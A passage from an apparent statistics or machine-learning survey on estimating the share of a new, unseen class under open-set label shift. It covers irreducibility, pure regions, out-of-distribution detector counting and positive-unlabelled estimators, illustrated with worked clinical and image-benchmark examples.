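In the example, $\rho = 0.5$ gives shares of 0.15 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.6 for the new class. The altered new class falls in the four cells with probabilities 0.175, 0.358, 0.175 and 0.292, and the target data do not change. A clinic could explain the same data by a new disease in 20% of patients, or by a more varied disease that often looks like A or B in 60% of patients. More unlabelled data would not help the clinic choose between these explanations.

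The data do set a lower limit on the new class's share. Since 70% of A's cases are confident A, a share of A above 0.3 would produce more confident A cases than the 0.21 in the target data. B's share can't exceed 0.5 for the same reason. Any shares of A and B up to these limits leave a remainder of zero or more in every cell, which could be the new class. The data are therefore compatible with any new share from 0.2 to 1. In this example the true share is 0.2, and most of the conditions in the literature describe when the true share is the smallest one compatible with the data.

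### Irreducibility

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, studied the problem with one known class. They had a sample of ordinary cases and an unlabelled sample that might also contain novel ones. To make the novel share identifiable, they imposed a condition on the novel distribution that later papers call irreducibility: the new class must not itself contain a portion of the known distribution. Formally, if $f_1$ is the known class and $f_2$ the new one, there must be no $\gamma > 0$ and no distribution $r$ for which

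$$f_2(x) = \gamma f_1(x) + (1-\gamma)\,r(x).$$

Suppose the known class is ordinary pneumonia and the new class is pneumonia from a new virus. If a tenth of the virus patients have X-rays with the same distribution as ordinary pneumonia, then $\gamma = 0.1$ and the condition fails. The condition still holds if the virus pneumonia resembles only mild cases of ordinary pneumonia, and ordinary pneumonia also produces severe cases that the virus never does, because no part of the virus class then covers the full range of ordinary pneumonia.

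Under irreducibility, the known share equals the largest amount of the known distribution that fits inside the target distribution. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) calls this the maximal proportion. It is the smallest value of the ratio

$$\frac{p_t(x)}{f_1(x)}$$

over all inputs that the known class can produce. An analyst can calculate it without any examples of the new class.

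Irreducibility can hold even when both classes can produce every possible input. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, give the case of two normal distributions with different means. Irreducibility holds exactly when the known class is at least as spread out as the new one, because the new class's density then becomes negligible relative to the known class's somewhere in the tails. For example, if the known class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new class has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the new class's density never falls below 11% of the known class's, so 11% of the new class could have the same distribution as the known class.

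The condition can also hold but be of little practical use. If both classes have standard deviation 1 and their means are only 1 apart, the new density doesn't drop to a hundredth of the known density until more than four standard deviations from the known class's mean. Only about 2 in 100,000 known cases lie that far out, so a sample of ordinary size has almost no data where the two classes separate cleanly.

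### Pure regions

A stronger condition avoids this problem by requiring a set of inputs that contains at least a fixed fraction of the known cases and none of the new ones. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, used such a condition to prove how quickly an estimate approaches the true share, where earlier work had shown only that it eventually does. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, named it the anchor set condition.

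With several known classes, the set must also exclude the other known classes, which makes it a pure region for one class. In the example, "confident A" is a pure region for A because it contains 70% of A's cases and none from B or N. Since 21% of the target data falls in it, A's share is $0.21/0.7 = 0.3$. "Confident B" is a pure region for B, and the same calculation gives B a share of $0.35/0.7 = 0.5$. N's share is the remaining 0.2.

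With finitely many possible inputs or score cells, irreducibility is equivalent to the existence of a pure region, because the ratio of the new class's probability to the known class's can reach zero only in a cell where the new class never occurs. The two conditions differ for continuous measurements, as the normal distributions illustrate.

An almost pure region still gives a nearly correct estimate. Suppose the only known class has share 0.8, and a region contains 55% of the known class's cases and 5% of the new class's. The region then holds $0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.45$ of the target data. Dividing by 0.55 gives an estimated known share of 0.818, which leaves 0.182 for the new class instead of the true 0.2. Ramaswamy and colleagues extended the anchor set condition to allow for this impurity and proved that the remaining error is small when the region contains few new cases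 compared with known ones.

### Conditions for several known classes

Sanderson and Scott extended irreducibility to many classes by requiring, for each class, that no mixture of the other classes contain a portion of it. They argue that this is reasonable for many real problems, because it holds whenever every class has some inputs that no other class could produce. Their example is handwritten digits, where a careless 4 may look like a 9 but some 4s are too clear to mistake for any other digit.

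The calculation needs such inputs only for the known classes, since the new class's share is whatever remains. In the worked example, no cell contains only N.

Garg and colleagues set out three conditions for open-set label shift with $k$ known classes. Weak positivity requires a set of inputs that the new class never produces and on which the known classes are linearly independent. Linear independence means that no known class is a weighted combination of the others, and BBSE requires the same of the columns of its confusion matrix. Strong positivity requires a pure region for every known class. Separability requires that the new class share no inputs with the known classes, which may overlap each other as long as they are linearly independent.

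| Condition | Is it necessary? | Is it sufficient? | Does the worked example meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak positivity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong positivity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separability | No | Yes | No, because N shares the unsure cells with A and B |

A different example meets separability but not strong positivity. Suppose A falls in three cells with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, B with 0.3, 0.7 and 0, and the new class only in the third cell. With true shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the target data fill the cells in the proportions 0.33, 0.47 and 0.20. Neither A nor B has a pure region. Considered alone, A could have a share of up to 0.55 and B up to 0.67, which add up to more than one. But A and B must fit together in the first two cells, which hold 80% of the data, so their shares can add up to at most 0.8. Only the true shares, 0.3 and 0.5, fit and reach that total.

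The same rule works under strong positivity. The analyst chooses the set of known-class shares with the largest total of the sets that fit the target data. If every known class has a pure region, each share reaches its upper limit, which is its true value.

Garg and colleagues prove that weak positivity is necessary when there are finitely many inputs and every class has a positive share. If the new class occurs at one of the inputs needed to tell the known classes apart, the analyst can count a little of the new class as known cases, adjust the known shares to match, and get another valid answer.

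### Why weak positivity is not enough

Weak positivity guarantees that the new class never appears in some useful set of inputs, but the analyst does not know which set. Garg and colleagues give an example with two known classes and five possible inputs in which two answers fit.

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Target data | New class, first answer | New class, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
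| $x_1$ | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.356 | 0.1700 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.207 | 0.0675 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.0065 |
| $x_4$ | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.0097 |
| $x_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0.305 | 0.7625 | 0.9839 |

In the first answer, the two known classes each have a share of 0.3, and the new class has a share of 0.4 and never occurs at $x_3$ or $x_4$. In the second, the known classes have shares of 0.19 and 0.5, and the new class has a share of 0.31 and never occurs at $x_1$ or $x_2$. Both answers reproduce the target data. At $x_1$, for instance, the first gives $0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.3 \times 0.56 + 0.4 \times 0.17 = 0.356$, and the second gives $0.19 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.56 = 0.356$.

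Both answers also satisfy weak positivity, but class 2 makes up 30% of the cases in one and 50% in the other. In a third answer, the shares are 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the new class does not occur at $x_2$ or $x_3$. The example meets neither of the sufficient conditions. Classes 1 and 2 occur at all the same inputs, so they have no pure regions, and in each answer the new class overlaps with them somewhere.

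The sufficient conditions are stricter than necessary. In a second example from Garg and colleagues, with two known classes and four inputs, both conditions fail but only one answer satisfies weak positivity. They found it by trying all six pairs of inputs that the new class might avoid, five of which led to impossible shares. An analyst could run the same search on other data, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the search is valid only if weak positivity holds.

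### The estimate when the condition fails

Suppose the new class in the four-cell example overlaps more with A, so that class N falls in the cells with probabilities 0.35, 0.45, 0.20 and 0. If the true shares are still 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the target data fill the cells in the proportions 0.28, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.35.

An analyst who still treats "confident A" as a pure region will calculate shares of $0.28/0.7 = 0.40$ for A and $0.35/0.7 = 0.50$ for B. That leaves 0.10 for the new class, half its true share. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, the analyst would report 100 cases of the new disease instead of 200, and 400 cases of A instead of 300.

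The missing half has gone to A because half of N is indistinguishable from A. The new distribution is an equal mixture of A and a class that falls in the cells with probabilities 0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, state the size of this error for one known class. If its true share is $\pi_1$ and the new class contains a portion $\gamma$ of its distribution, the estimate approaches

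$$\pi_1 + (1-\pi_1)\,\gamma.$$

An analyst with a labelled sample of the new class could measure $\gamma$ and correct for it. Sanderson and Scott do this in a two-class problem where they have labelled examples of both classes, but open-set label shift provides no labelled examples of the new class.

The estimate can be too low but not too high, so it is still useful as a lower bound on the new class's share. The true shares always fit the target data, so the largest total known share that fits is at least as large as the true total. The remainder, which is the estimate, therefore can't exceed the true new share. An estimate of 0.10 means that at least 10% of the cases are new. This argument relies on label shift, and it fails if the known classes look different than they did in training.

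The individual known shares have no similar guarantee. In the example with five inputs, the known shares total at most 0.69, so the new share is at least 0.31. This bound is correct if the first answer is the true one, since the new share is then 0.4. But when the known shares total 0.69, class 2's share is between 0.48 and 0.50, far above its true 0.30, and class 1's is about 0.20, which is too low.

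The bound also depends on how finely the analyst divides the classifier's scores. With only the two predicted labels, the BBSE estimates fit the target data perfectly in both versions of the example. They add up to one, so the lower bound on the new class's share is zero. Using the four cells raises the bound to 0.10 in one version and 0.20 in the other. With unlimited data, dividing the scores more finely can raise the bound further but never lowers it.

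With a finite sample, the estimate can exceed the true new share. In the original example, the estimate of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.022 with 1,000 target cases, even if the analyst knows the source distributions exactly, so about half of samples will give an estimate above 0.2.

Finer divisions make this much worse, because the method uses the smallest ratio and random variation makes some ratios small. Suppose there is no new class, and an analyst divides the one known class into 100 equally likely bins. With 1,000 target cases, each bin should hold about 10, but the emptiest will typically hold about 3. The smallest ratio is then about 0.3, and the analyst would conclude that about 70% of the cases are new.

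An analyst can guard against this by choosing a few large regions in advance and allowing for sampling error in each. Blanchard and colleagues constructed a one-sided confidence interval for the new class's share that is valid for any distributions. Without an assumption about the new class, such an interval can only give a lower bound, because the target data could always have come entirely from the new class.

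### How to judge the condition

Target data alone can't confirm that a region is pure. The four-cell proportions of 0.28, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.35 could come from a new class with share 0.2 that overlaps "confident A", or from one with share 0.1 that avoids it. The second explanation satisfies strong positivity, but in the example it is wrong. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, 2026) makes the general point that a known sample and an unlabelled mixture determine at most the maximal proportion. It adds that it is even harder to certify from a finite sample that a class never occurs in a region, especially with continuous data.

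An analyst therefore has to rely on knowledge of the subject. Zhu and colleagues show that irreducibility holds exactly when the probability that a target case belongs to the known class reaches one, or comes arbitrarily close to it, for some inputs. In the overlap example, the highest probability of A is 75%, in the "confident A" cell, where A accounts for 0.21 of the 0.28 total. A doctor can ask whether any finding would make a diagnosis of A certain, even during an outbreak of an unknown disease. If no finding would, A has no pure region.

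Zhu and colleagues describe three applications in which probably no feature values are unique to the class seen in training. In the first, a detector measures gamma rays from caesium-137 mixed with background radiation. The background covers a wider range of energies, including every energy the caesium emits. In the second, a company uses data on past buyers to estimate how many people in a new population will buy, but no set of customer characteristics makes a purchase certain. The third concerns health surveys in which some people conceal a condition such as smoking. If people of every kind sometimes conceal it, no set of characteristics identifies a person who will certainly report it.

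These cases suggest two warning signs when using a classifier. A broad new class, such as a collection of many unrelated diseases, is more likely to include inputs that usually come from only one known class. Inputs that carry little information, such as a few demographic variables, may leave the class of every case uncertain. Standard benchmarks are a poor test of either problem. Zhu and colleagues note that irreducibility holds in many common machine learning datasets, and they had to move some positive examples into the negative class to create violations.

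With source data alone, an analyst can also withhold each known class in turn and check whether the others keep their pure regions. A failure is a clear warning, but success shows only that the known classes are distinct from each other, and the new disease may resemble A more closely than B does.

The most direct check is to label some target cases from the region assumed to be pure. If doctors examine 100 randomly chosen "confident A" patients and about 25 have something else, the region is not pure.

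### Estimation without irreducibility

The same labels can correct the estimate. Zhu and colleagues prove that a known class's true share equals the smallest ratio within a region multiplied by that class's highest probability there. In the overlap example, the ratio for "confident A" is 0.40 and the probability of A there is 0.75, so A's share is $0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.30$. B's share is still 0.50, which leaves the new class's full share of 0.20.

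Their method, subsampling MPE (SuMPE), uses this result and works with any existing estimator. Mixture proportion estimation (MPE) means finding how much of an unlabelled mixture comes from a known group. For each target case, the analyst first sets an upper limit on the probability that it belongs to the known class. The procedure keeps each case at random with probability equal to its limit, applies the estimator to the cases that remain, and multiplies the result by the fraction kept.

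With a limit of 0.75 for "confident A" and 1 elsewhere, the procedure keeps 93% of the target cases. Confident A cases make up $0.21/0.93 = 0.226$ of these, so A's share is 0.323 among the cases kept and $0.323 \times 0.93 = 0.30$ of the original data. The procedure discards a quarter of the confident A cases, which is as many as N contributes to that cell.

The limit does not have to be exact. If the doctors can say only that at most 90% of confident A patients have A, the estimate for A is 0.36 and the estimate for the new class is 0.14, which is still too low but closer to the true share than 0.10. Zhu and colleagues prove that a valid upper limit never increases the error. This guarantee does not hold if the limit is too low. A limit of 0.6, for example, would give A a share of 0.24 and the new class 0.26, above its true share.

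Zhu and colleagues tested four existing estimators in ten settings where irreducibility failed. Subsampling reduced the average error in 38 of the 40 comparisons. On simulated gamma-ray data, one estimator's average error fell from 0.095 to 0.019. In every setting, the procedure used helpful extra information, such as physical knowledge of the background or labelled cases from a related population. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst needs some knowledge of this kind and may have to work out the limits separately for each application.

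Regrouping, an earlier method by Yao and colleagues, is meant to work without this knowledge by moving some unlabelled cases into the known sample. Zhu and colleagues prove that its practical version always lowers the estimate of the known share. This can help when the original estimate is too high, but it introduces an error when the original is correct. It can also overcorrect. On the gamma-ray data, it raised one estimator's average error from 0.045 to 0.117.

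Other approaches replace the pure region with a different assumption. Liu and colleagues use a density ratio model, which restricts how the class distributions may differ and allows the new class to overlap with all the known ones. Kanamori and colleagues assume that each class has at least one pair of measurements that are independent within that class. Their method needs several unlabelled samples that contain the same classes in different proportions, such as data from several hospitals, and at least as many samples as classes. It adds and subtracts these samples to construct candidate classes, then uses held-out data to check whether the two measurements are independent in each candidate. A poor result counts against the candidate, so unlabelled data can contradict consequences of the assumption, although a good result does not prove that the true class has this independence.

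## Counting with an out-of-distribution detector

A team that already runs an out-of-distribution detector can estimate the new class's share more simply by counting the cases the detector flags as unfamiliar. This count is rarely right, because the detector also flags some known cases and misses some new ones.

Let $R$ be the fraction of target cases that the detector flags. Let the detection rate $D$ be the fraction of new cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$ the fraction of known target cases it flags. Then

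$$R = \pi_{k+1} D + (1-\pi_{k+1})F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_{k+1} = \frac{R-F}{D-F}.$$

In the worked example, a detector that flags every case in the two unsure cells would flag $0.27 + 0.17 = 0.44$ of the target data, more than twice N's true share of 0.2. These cells contain 30% of A, 30% of B and all of N, so $F = 0.3$ and $D = 1$. The formula gives the correct share, $(0.44-0.3)/0.7 = 0.20$.

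This is BBSE with two classes, "known" and "new", and two labels, "unflagged" and "flagged". BBSE needs the error rates for both classes. Source data show how often the detector flags known cases, but they contain no new cases from which to measure $D$.

The result is less accurate if the detector flags only the "unsure A" cell. It then flags 0.27 of the target data. In the source data, where A and B are equally common, its false-alarm rate is 0.15. An analyst who uses that rate and assumes that the detector catches every new case will estimate the new share as $(0.27-0.15)/0.85 = 0.141$. But the detector catches only 80% of N, and its false-alarm rate in the target data is 0.1375.

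| False-alarm rate used | Detection rate used | Estimated new share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (source data) | 1 (assumed) | 0.141 |
| 0.1375 (true) | 1 (assumed) | 0.154 |
| 0.15 (source data) | 0.8 (true) | 0.185 |
| 0.1375 (true) | 0.8 (true) | 0.200 |

### Full detection as a lower bound

Assuming full detection can't make the estimate too high if the false-alarm rate is right and the samples are large. Setting $D = 1$ in the formula, when the true detection rate is $D$, gives

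$$\frac{R-F}{1-F} = \pi_{k+1}\,\frac{D-F}{1-F}.$$

The fraction on the right is at most one, because a detector can catch at most all of the new cases. In the example it is 0.768, so a true share of 0.2 is estimated as 0.154.

Under this assumption, the unflagged cases form a region that contains none of the new class. If both unsure cells are flagged, the unflagged cases are "confident A" and "confident B", which are pure regions, so the estimate is exact. If only "unsure A" is flagged, a fifth of N goes unflagged and the estimate is too low.

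A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually weakens this bound. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured both effects in a collection of 3.1 million images from an industrial sorting machine. Among new items similar to the known ones, the best detector missed an average of 35.7% when the threshold was set to keep 95% of known items, and 54.6% when it was set to keep 99%. If 20% of items were new, an estimate that assumes the detector catches every new item would be 12.5% at the looser threshold and 9.0% at the stricter one.

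### False alarms when the known classes shift

Under label shift, the detector's false-alarm rate for each known class stays the same. The overall rate still changes, because it is an average weighted by how common each class is:

$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_{k+1}}\,F_j,$$

where $F_j$ is the fraction of class $j$ that the detector flags. The detector that flags "unsure A" has rates of 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. If a clinic had no new disease but 90% of its patients had A, the detector would flag 19% of them. With the source rate of 0.15, the formula would then give a new share of 4.7%, or 47 imaginary cases among 1,000 patients. The lower bound fails here because the assumed false-alarm rate is too low.

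False-alarm rates can differ widely between known classes. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) tested a detector on time series from a space launcher's engine. At one threshold, the detector flagged none of the series from three known classes and 9 of the 60 from a fourth. If the fourth class grew from 10% to 50% of the known cases, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1.5% to 7.5% without any new class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a similar problem with the cat category of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. On two neural networks, cats scored as borderline new even when the detector's known data included cat images.

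Setting a separate threshold for each group can even out false alarms when the groups are visible. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) studied systems that draw a box around each object in an image. A single threshold rejected known objects unevenly and found no new objects among the large boxes. Comparing each box only with others of its size evened out the false alarms and raised the AUROC from 71 to 92. AUROC measures how well a score ranks new cases above known ones, with 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect ranking. A clinic cannot set a threshold for each disease in this way because a patient's true class, unlike box size, is not visible in target data.

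The clinic also can't take the mix of known classes from BBSE, because BBSE has already counted N's cases as A and B. Its shares of 0.475 and 0.525 imply a false-alarm rate of 0.1475, still above the true 0.1375. It is safer to use the highest rate of any known class. With $F = 0.2$, the estimate under full detection is $(0.27-0.2)/0.8 = 0.0875$, which is a valid lower bound for any mix of A and B but less than half the true share. Flagging both unsure cells works better because the false-alarm rate is then 0.3 for each known class, whatever the mix.

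### Detection rates for different new classes

Data from the known classes are enough to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, but *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that weighing false alarms against missed new cases requires examples of the new class. Without such examples, a detection rate from a published benchmark may not be reliable, because benchmarks show that the rate depends heavily on what the new class is.

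Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors on four sorting tasks. They used other foods as "near" new classes, non-food objects as "far" ones, and photographs from unrelated public datasets as "extreme" ones. The best detector was GRAM, which compares activity in a network's intermediate layers with the activity that known cases produce. When set to keep 95% of known items, it missed on average 35.7% of near items, 19.8% of far items and none of the extreme ones.

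Results for individual classes varied much more. The table below applies GRAM's miss rates for five new classes, from a network trained on seven classes of almond products, to a hypothetical batch in which 20% of items are new. It assumes a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column shows what an analyst would calculate by assuming that GRAM detects every new item.

| New class | Missed by GRAM | Flagged in the batch | Estimated new share |
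|---|---|---|---|
| Rye flakes | 93.4% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| Wood pellets | 90.6% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| Blanched peanuts | 79.4% | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Cigarette butts | 57.6% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| One class of glass shards | 31.6% | 17.7% | 13.3% |

The same true share produces estimates between 0.3% and 13.3%. The detector flags rye flakes only slightly more often than almonds, so even a large contamination barely changes the flagged rate. A person could not easily have predicted these differences by looking at the items. Krumpl and colleagues found the confusion with peanuts understandable, but wood pellets are clearly different from almonds and GRAM missed almost all of them.

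Miss rates vary similarly on general photographs. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared detectors on a network trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 categories. Its own method had the lowest average miss rate, 39.2%. That method missed 70.0% of images in SSB-Hard, a set of near classes, and 15.2% in iNaturalist, a set of far classes. Another method, RMDS++, missed 84.1% and 12.1% on the same two sets. Similarity to the known classes is only a rough guide to the miss rate, though, since the paper's method missed 41.9% of images in NINCO, a near set, and 42.9% in a far set of textures.

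Models trained on both images and text have not removed the difficulty. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) still missed 60.9% of NINCO images while keeping 95% of known ones. It missed 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images when the known data were CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer categories, but 37.3% of CIFAR-100 images when the two were swapped. A detection rate therefore depends on which data are known and which are new.

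Comparing several detectors may not expose the problem, because they can miss the same kinds of input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scored several kinds of unfamiliar input with different detectors trained on CIFAR-10. The detectors all ranked these kinds in a similar order, with flipped images and images with small adversarial changes scoring closer to the known data than butterflies and handwritten digits. Scores for the different kinds also overlapped heavily, so an analyst could not easily use them to identify which kind had appeared and look up its detection rate.

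*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a reason for these failures. Many detectors check whether the network computes unusual features for an input or makes an unconfident prediction. An input from a new class can produce ordinary features and a confident prediction, because the network learned only the features that help separate the known classes. The best way to measure distance from the known data also depends on the new data, which the detector's designer has not seen.

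### Estimating the rates with reference examples

*Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector with maximum likelihood and uses a reference set in place of the missing examples of the new class. The method needs two models. The known-class classifier gives each case a probability for each of the $k$ known classes, assuming the case belongs to one of them. The detector gives the probability $d(x)$ that the case belongs to the new class. Neither model needs retraining when the class shares change.

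Most detectors produce a score, which the reference set also helps convert into a probability. For their smaller datasets, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to separate known images from reference images using the detector's score. For the largest, they set a threshold halfway between the two groups' median scores, which makes $d(x)$ either 0 or 1. They created the reference images by blending known images with random noise, usually 80% image and 20% noise.

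The method then has three stages. $D$ is now the average of $d(x)$ over the reference examples, and $F$ is its average over the known source cases. When $d(x)$ is always 0 or 1, $D$ equals the detection rate and $F$ equals the false-alarm rate.

The detector's probabilities assume some proportion of new cases, just as a classifier's probabilities assume the source shares. The first stage recovers this proportion, $s_{k+1}$. The average of a calibrated detector's probabilities over a pool of cases equals the proportion of new cases in the pool, so

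$$s_{k+1} = s_{k+1}D + (1-s_{k+1})F, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s_{k+1} = \frac{F}{1-D+F}.$$

In the worked example, suppose the reference examples look exactly like N and the detector learned from equal numbers of known and reference cases. The detector then gives "new" a probability of 0.842 for "unsure A", 0.571 for "unsure B" and zero elsewhere. The averages are $D = 0.788$ and $F = 0.212$, and the formula correctly returns 0.5.

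The second stage is EM with one extra class. It multiplies the classifier's probabilities by $1-d(x)$ and adds $d(x)$ as the probability of class $k+1$. It also multiplies the source shares of the known classes by $1-s_{k+1}$ and adds $s_{k+1}$, so that both lists sum to one. EM then reweights all $k+1$ probabilities by the ratio of target to source share, as in ordinary MLLS. With unlimited data, EM on the four cells converges to the true shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. It succeeds where MLLS failed because the detector provides N's distribution over the four cells.

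This stage requires both models to give correct probabilities and the new class to have the same distribution as the reference examples. Ye and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, EM reaches the maximum-likelihood estimate of the class shares.

Detectors are often badly calibrated, so the third stage corrects the new share using a weaker assumption. The detector's probabilities may be wrong, provided that their average over new target cases matches their average over the reference set, and their average over known cases is the same in source and target. The estimate is

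$$\hat\pi_{k+1} = \frac{R-F}{D-F},$$

where $R$ is the average of $d(x)$ over the target data. This is the flagged-rate formula again, with a detection rate borrowed from the reference examples. The average over known cases stays the same if every known class has the same average or if the balance of known classes has not changed. In the four-cell example neither holds exactly. The averages are 0.226 for A and 0.198 for B, and the formula gives 0.195 instead of 0.200.

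Ye and colleagues bound the sampling error of this stage. If $n$ is the size of the smallest of the source, reference and target samples, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$|\hat\pi_{k+1}-\pi_{k+1}| \le \frac{1}{|D-F|}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The 95% bound is 0.12 for the detector that flags both unsure cells, with $D - F = 0.7$ and 1,000 cases in each sample. When $D$ and $F$ are close, the bound is too large to be useful. At GRAM's rates for rye flakes, it would exceed 5, although a share can't exceed 1. The bound covers only random error, not the error that arises when the reference set looks different from the new class.

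Ye and colleagues' implementation applies the correction to the new share from EM rather than to the detector's average output. They prove that the two are equal when $d(x)$ is always 0 or 1 and the balance of known classes is unchanged. Otherwise, the bound does not directly apply to the method's estimate.

### Results with noise as the reference

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet as known data, with near and far image sets as the new class. Ye and colleagues varied the balance of known classes and tested new-to-known image ratios of 1:1, 1:10 and 1:100. They combined their method with five existing detectors.

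The following table shows results for the hardest of these mixtures, in which half of the target images are new and the most common known class is ten times as common as the rarest. The error is the average squared error in the known classes' weights. A class's weight is its share of the known target images divided by its share of the source images. OpenMax models how the features of each known class vary, and the maximum-logit detector uses the classifier's highest raw score.

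| Known data | New images | Assume no shift | BBSE | MLLS | Ye et al., OpenMax | Ye et al., maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.487 | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.068 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.487 | 0.400 | 0.458 | 0.186 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.426 | 0.529 | 0.870 | 0.387 | 0.323 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.426 | 4.118 | 9.656 | 2.223 | 1.289 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.436 | 0.564 | 1.152 | 0.699 | 0.194 |
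| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.436 | 1.148 | 4.095 | 2.500 | 0.118 |

With the maximum-logit detector, the method beat BBSE and MLLS in every row. With other detectors, it sometimes did worse than BBSE. OpenMax did so in both ImageNet rows, and ASH had an error of 0.280 on CIFAR-10 with near images, against BBSE's 0.172. On CIFAR-100 with far images, all five detectors did worse than assuming that the known classes had not shifted. Errors above 1 there suggest that many new images were still assigned to a few of the 100 labels.

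The advantage can disappear when the new class is rare. With one new image per hundred known ones on CIFAR-10, MLLS had an error of 0.002 in the near setting, compared with 0.007 for the maximum-logit version. On ImageNet-200 the new method kept its lead. OpenMax, which had done badly when half the images were new, was now the best detector, and its error was 0.022, compared with 0.099 for MLLS.

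These errors concern the balance of known classes. For the new class's share, Ye and colleagues plotted estimates against the true values. Before the third stage, the estimates rose roughly linearly with the true share but were often some distance from it. The correction brought them closer. The flagged-rate identity predicts this linear relationship, since $R$ equals $F$ plus $(D-F)$ times the new class's share.

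### When the reference differs from the new class

If the false-alarm rate is right but the reference examples have a detection rate of $D_{\text{ref}}$ instead of the new class's $D$, the third stage approaches

$$\pi_{k+1}\,\frac{D-F}{D_{\text{ref}}-F}.$$

The estimate is too low when the reference examples are easier to detect than the absent class, and too high when they are harder. In the worked example with only "unsure A" flagged, the estimate is 0.154 if the detector catches every reference example, the same as assuming full detection. If it catches only 60% of them, the estimate is 0.286 and is no longer a lower bound.

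Artificial reference items are likely to be easier to detect than a real new class that is near the known ones. Krumpl and colleagues also tested 25 kinds of synthetic image, including simulated camera failures and corrupted data. GRAM missed 0.4% of these images, compared with 35.7% of near items. If a near class made up 20% of the deployed data, an analyst who used the synthetic images as the reference would estimate its share at about 12.5%.

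Ye and colleagues varied the noise in their reference images from 10% to 50% and described the results as stable. With OpenMax on CIFAR-100 and equal numbers of known and near new images, the error ranged from 0.396 to 0.486. The error therefore changed little with the amount of noise, but all the reference sets were noisy versions of known images, so the experiment does not show how much the estimate would change with a different kind of reference.

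A detector can also be fitted to real images from outside the known classes, but it can learn to recognise their source. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors using outside datasets and tested them on new images from both those datasets and held-out ones. On CIFAR-100, a linear detector using all the network's features had an AUROC of 94.5 on familiar datasets and 74.7 on held-out ones. A score fitted without outside data reached 80.8, so the outside examples made the detector worse at detecting images from unfamiliar sources.

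Choosing a single constant on a designated validation dataset caused no such loss. The logistic regression that Ye and colleagues use is similarly simple, with a slope and an intercept, and it doesn't change how the detector ranks cases. But counting also requires the detector's average output on the real new class, and even a simple conversion estimates that average from the reference examples.

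A network's features may contain the information needed to tell new data from known data even when the detector can't use it. In one test in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, CIFAR-100 was the known data and CIFAR-10 was the new data. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both reached an AUROC of 95.3, while the best detector without such examples reached 63.5. Target data contain unlabelled examples of the new class, and positive-unlabelled estimators learn from these instead of relying on a reference set.

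## Estimating the new share with positive-unlabelled learning

Positive-unlabelled (PU) estimators compare the labelled source cases directly with the unlabelled target cases. They are simplest when the known classes have the same relative proportions in both. The analyst can then treat the known classes as one group and estimate the share of the target data that comes from it, a task called mixture proportion estimation.

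A and B are equally common in the worked example's source data. To fit this case, suppose they are also equally common in the target data, with a share of 0.4 each. The new class N still has a share of 0.2.

### The smallest ratio

Let $\alpha = 1-\pi_{k+1}$ be the known share, which is 0.8 here. For any region $R$ of inputs or scores, let $S(R)$, $T(R)$ and $N(R)$ be the fractions of source, target and new-class cases that fall in it. The target data are a mixture, so

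$$T(R) = \alpha\,S(R) + (1-\alpha)\,N(R), \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{T(R)}{S(R)} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\frac{N(R)}{S(R)} \;\ge\; \alpha.$$

The ratio is never below the known share, and it equals the known share when the region contains no new cases. The smallest ratio over all regions therefore estimates the known share.

| Score cell | Source data | Target data | Target divided by source |
|---|---|---|---|
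| Confident A | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Unsure A | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.87 |
| Unsure B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 1.07 |
| Confident B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The smallest ratio is 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for the new class. Jain, White and colleagues (2016) proved in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* that the only shares for the known classes that fit the data are those from zero up to the smallest ratio. Under irreducibility, the largest share that fits is the true one.

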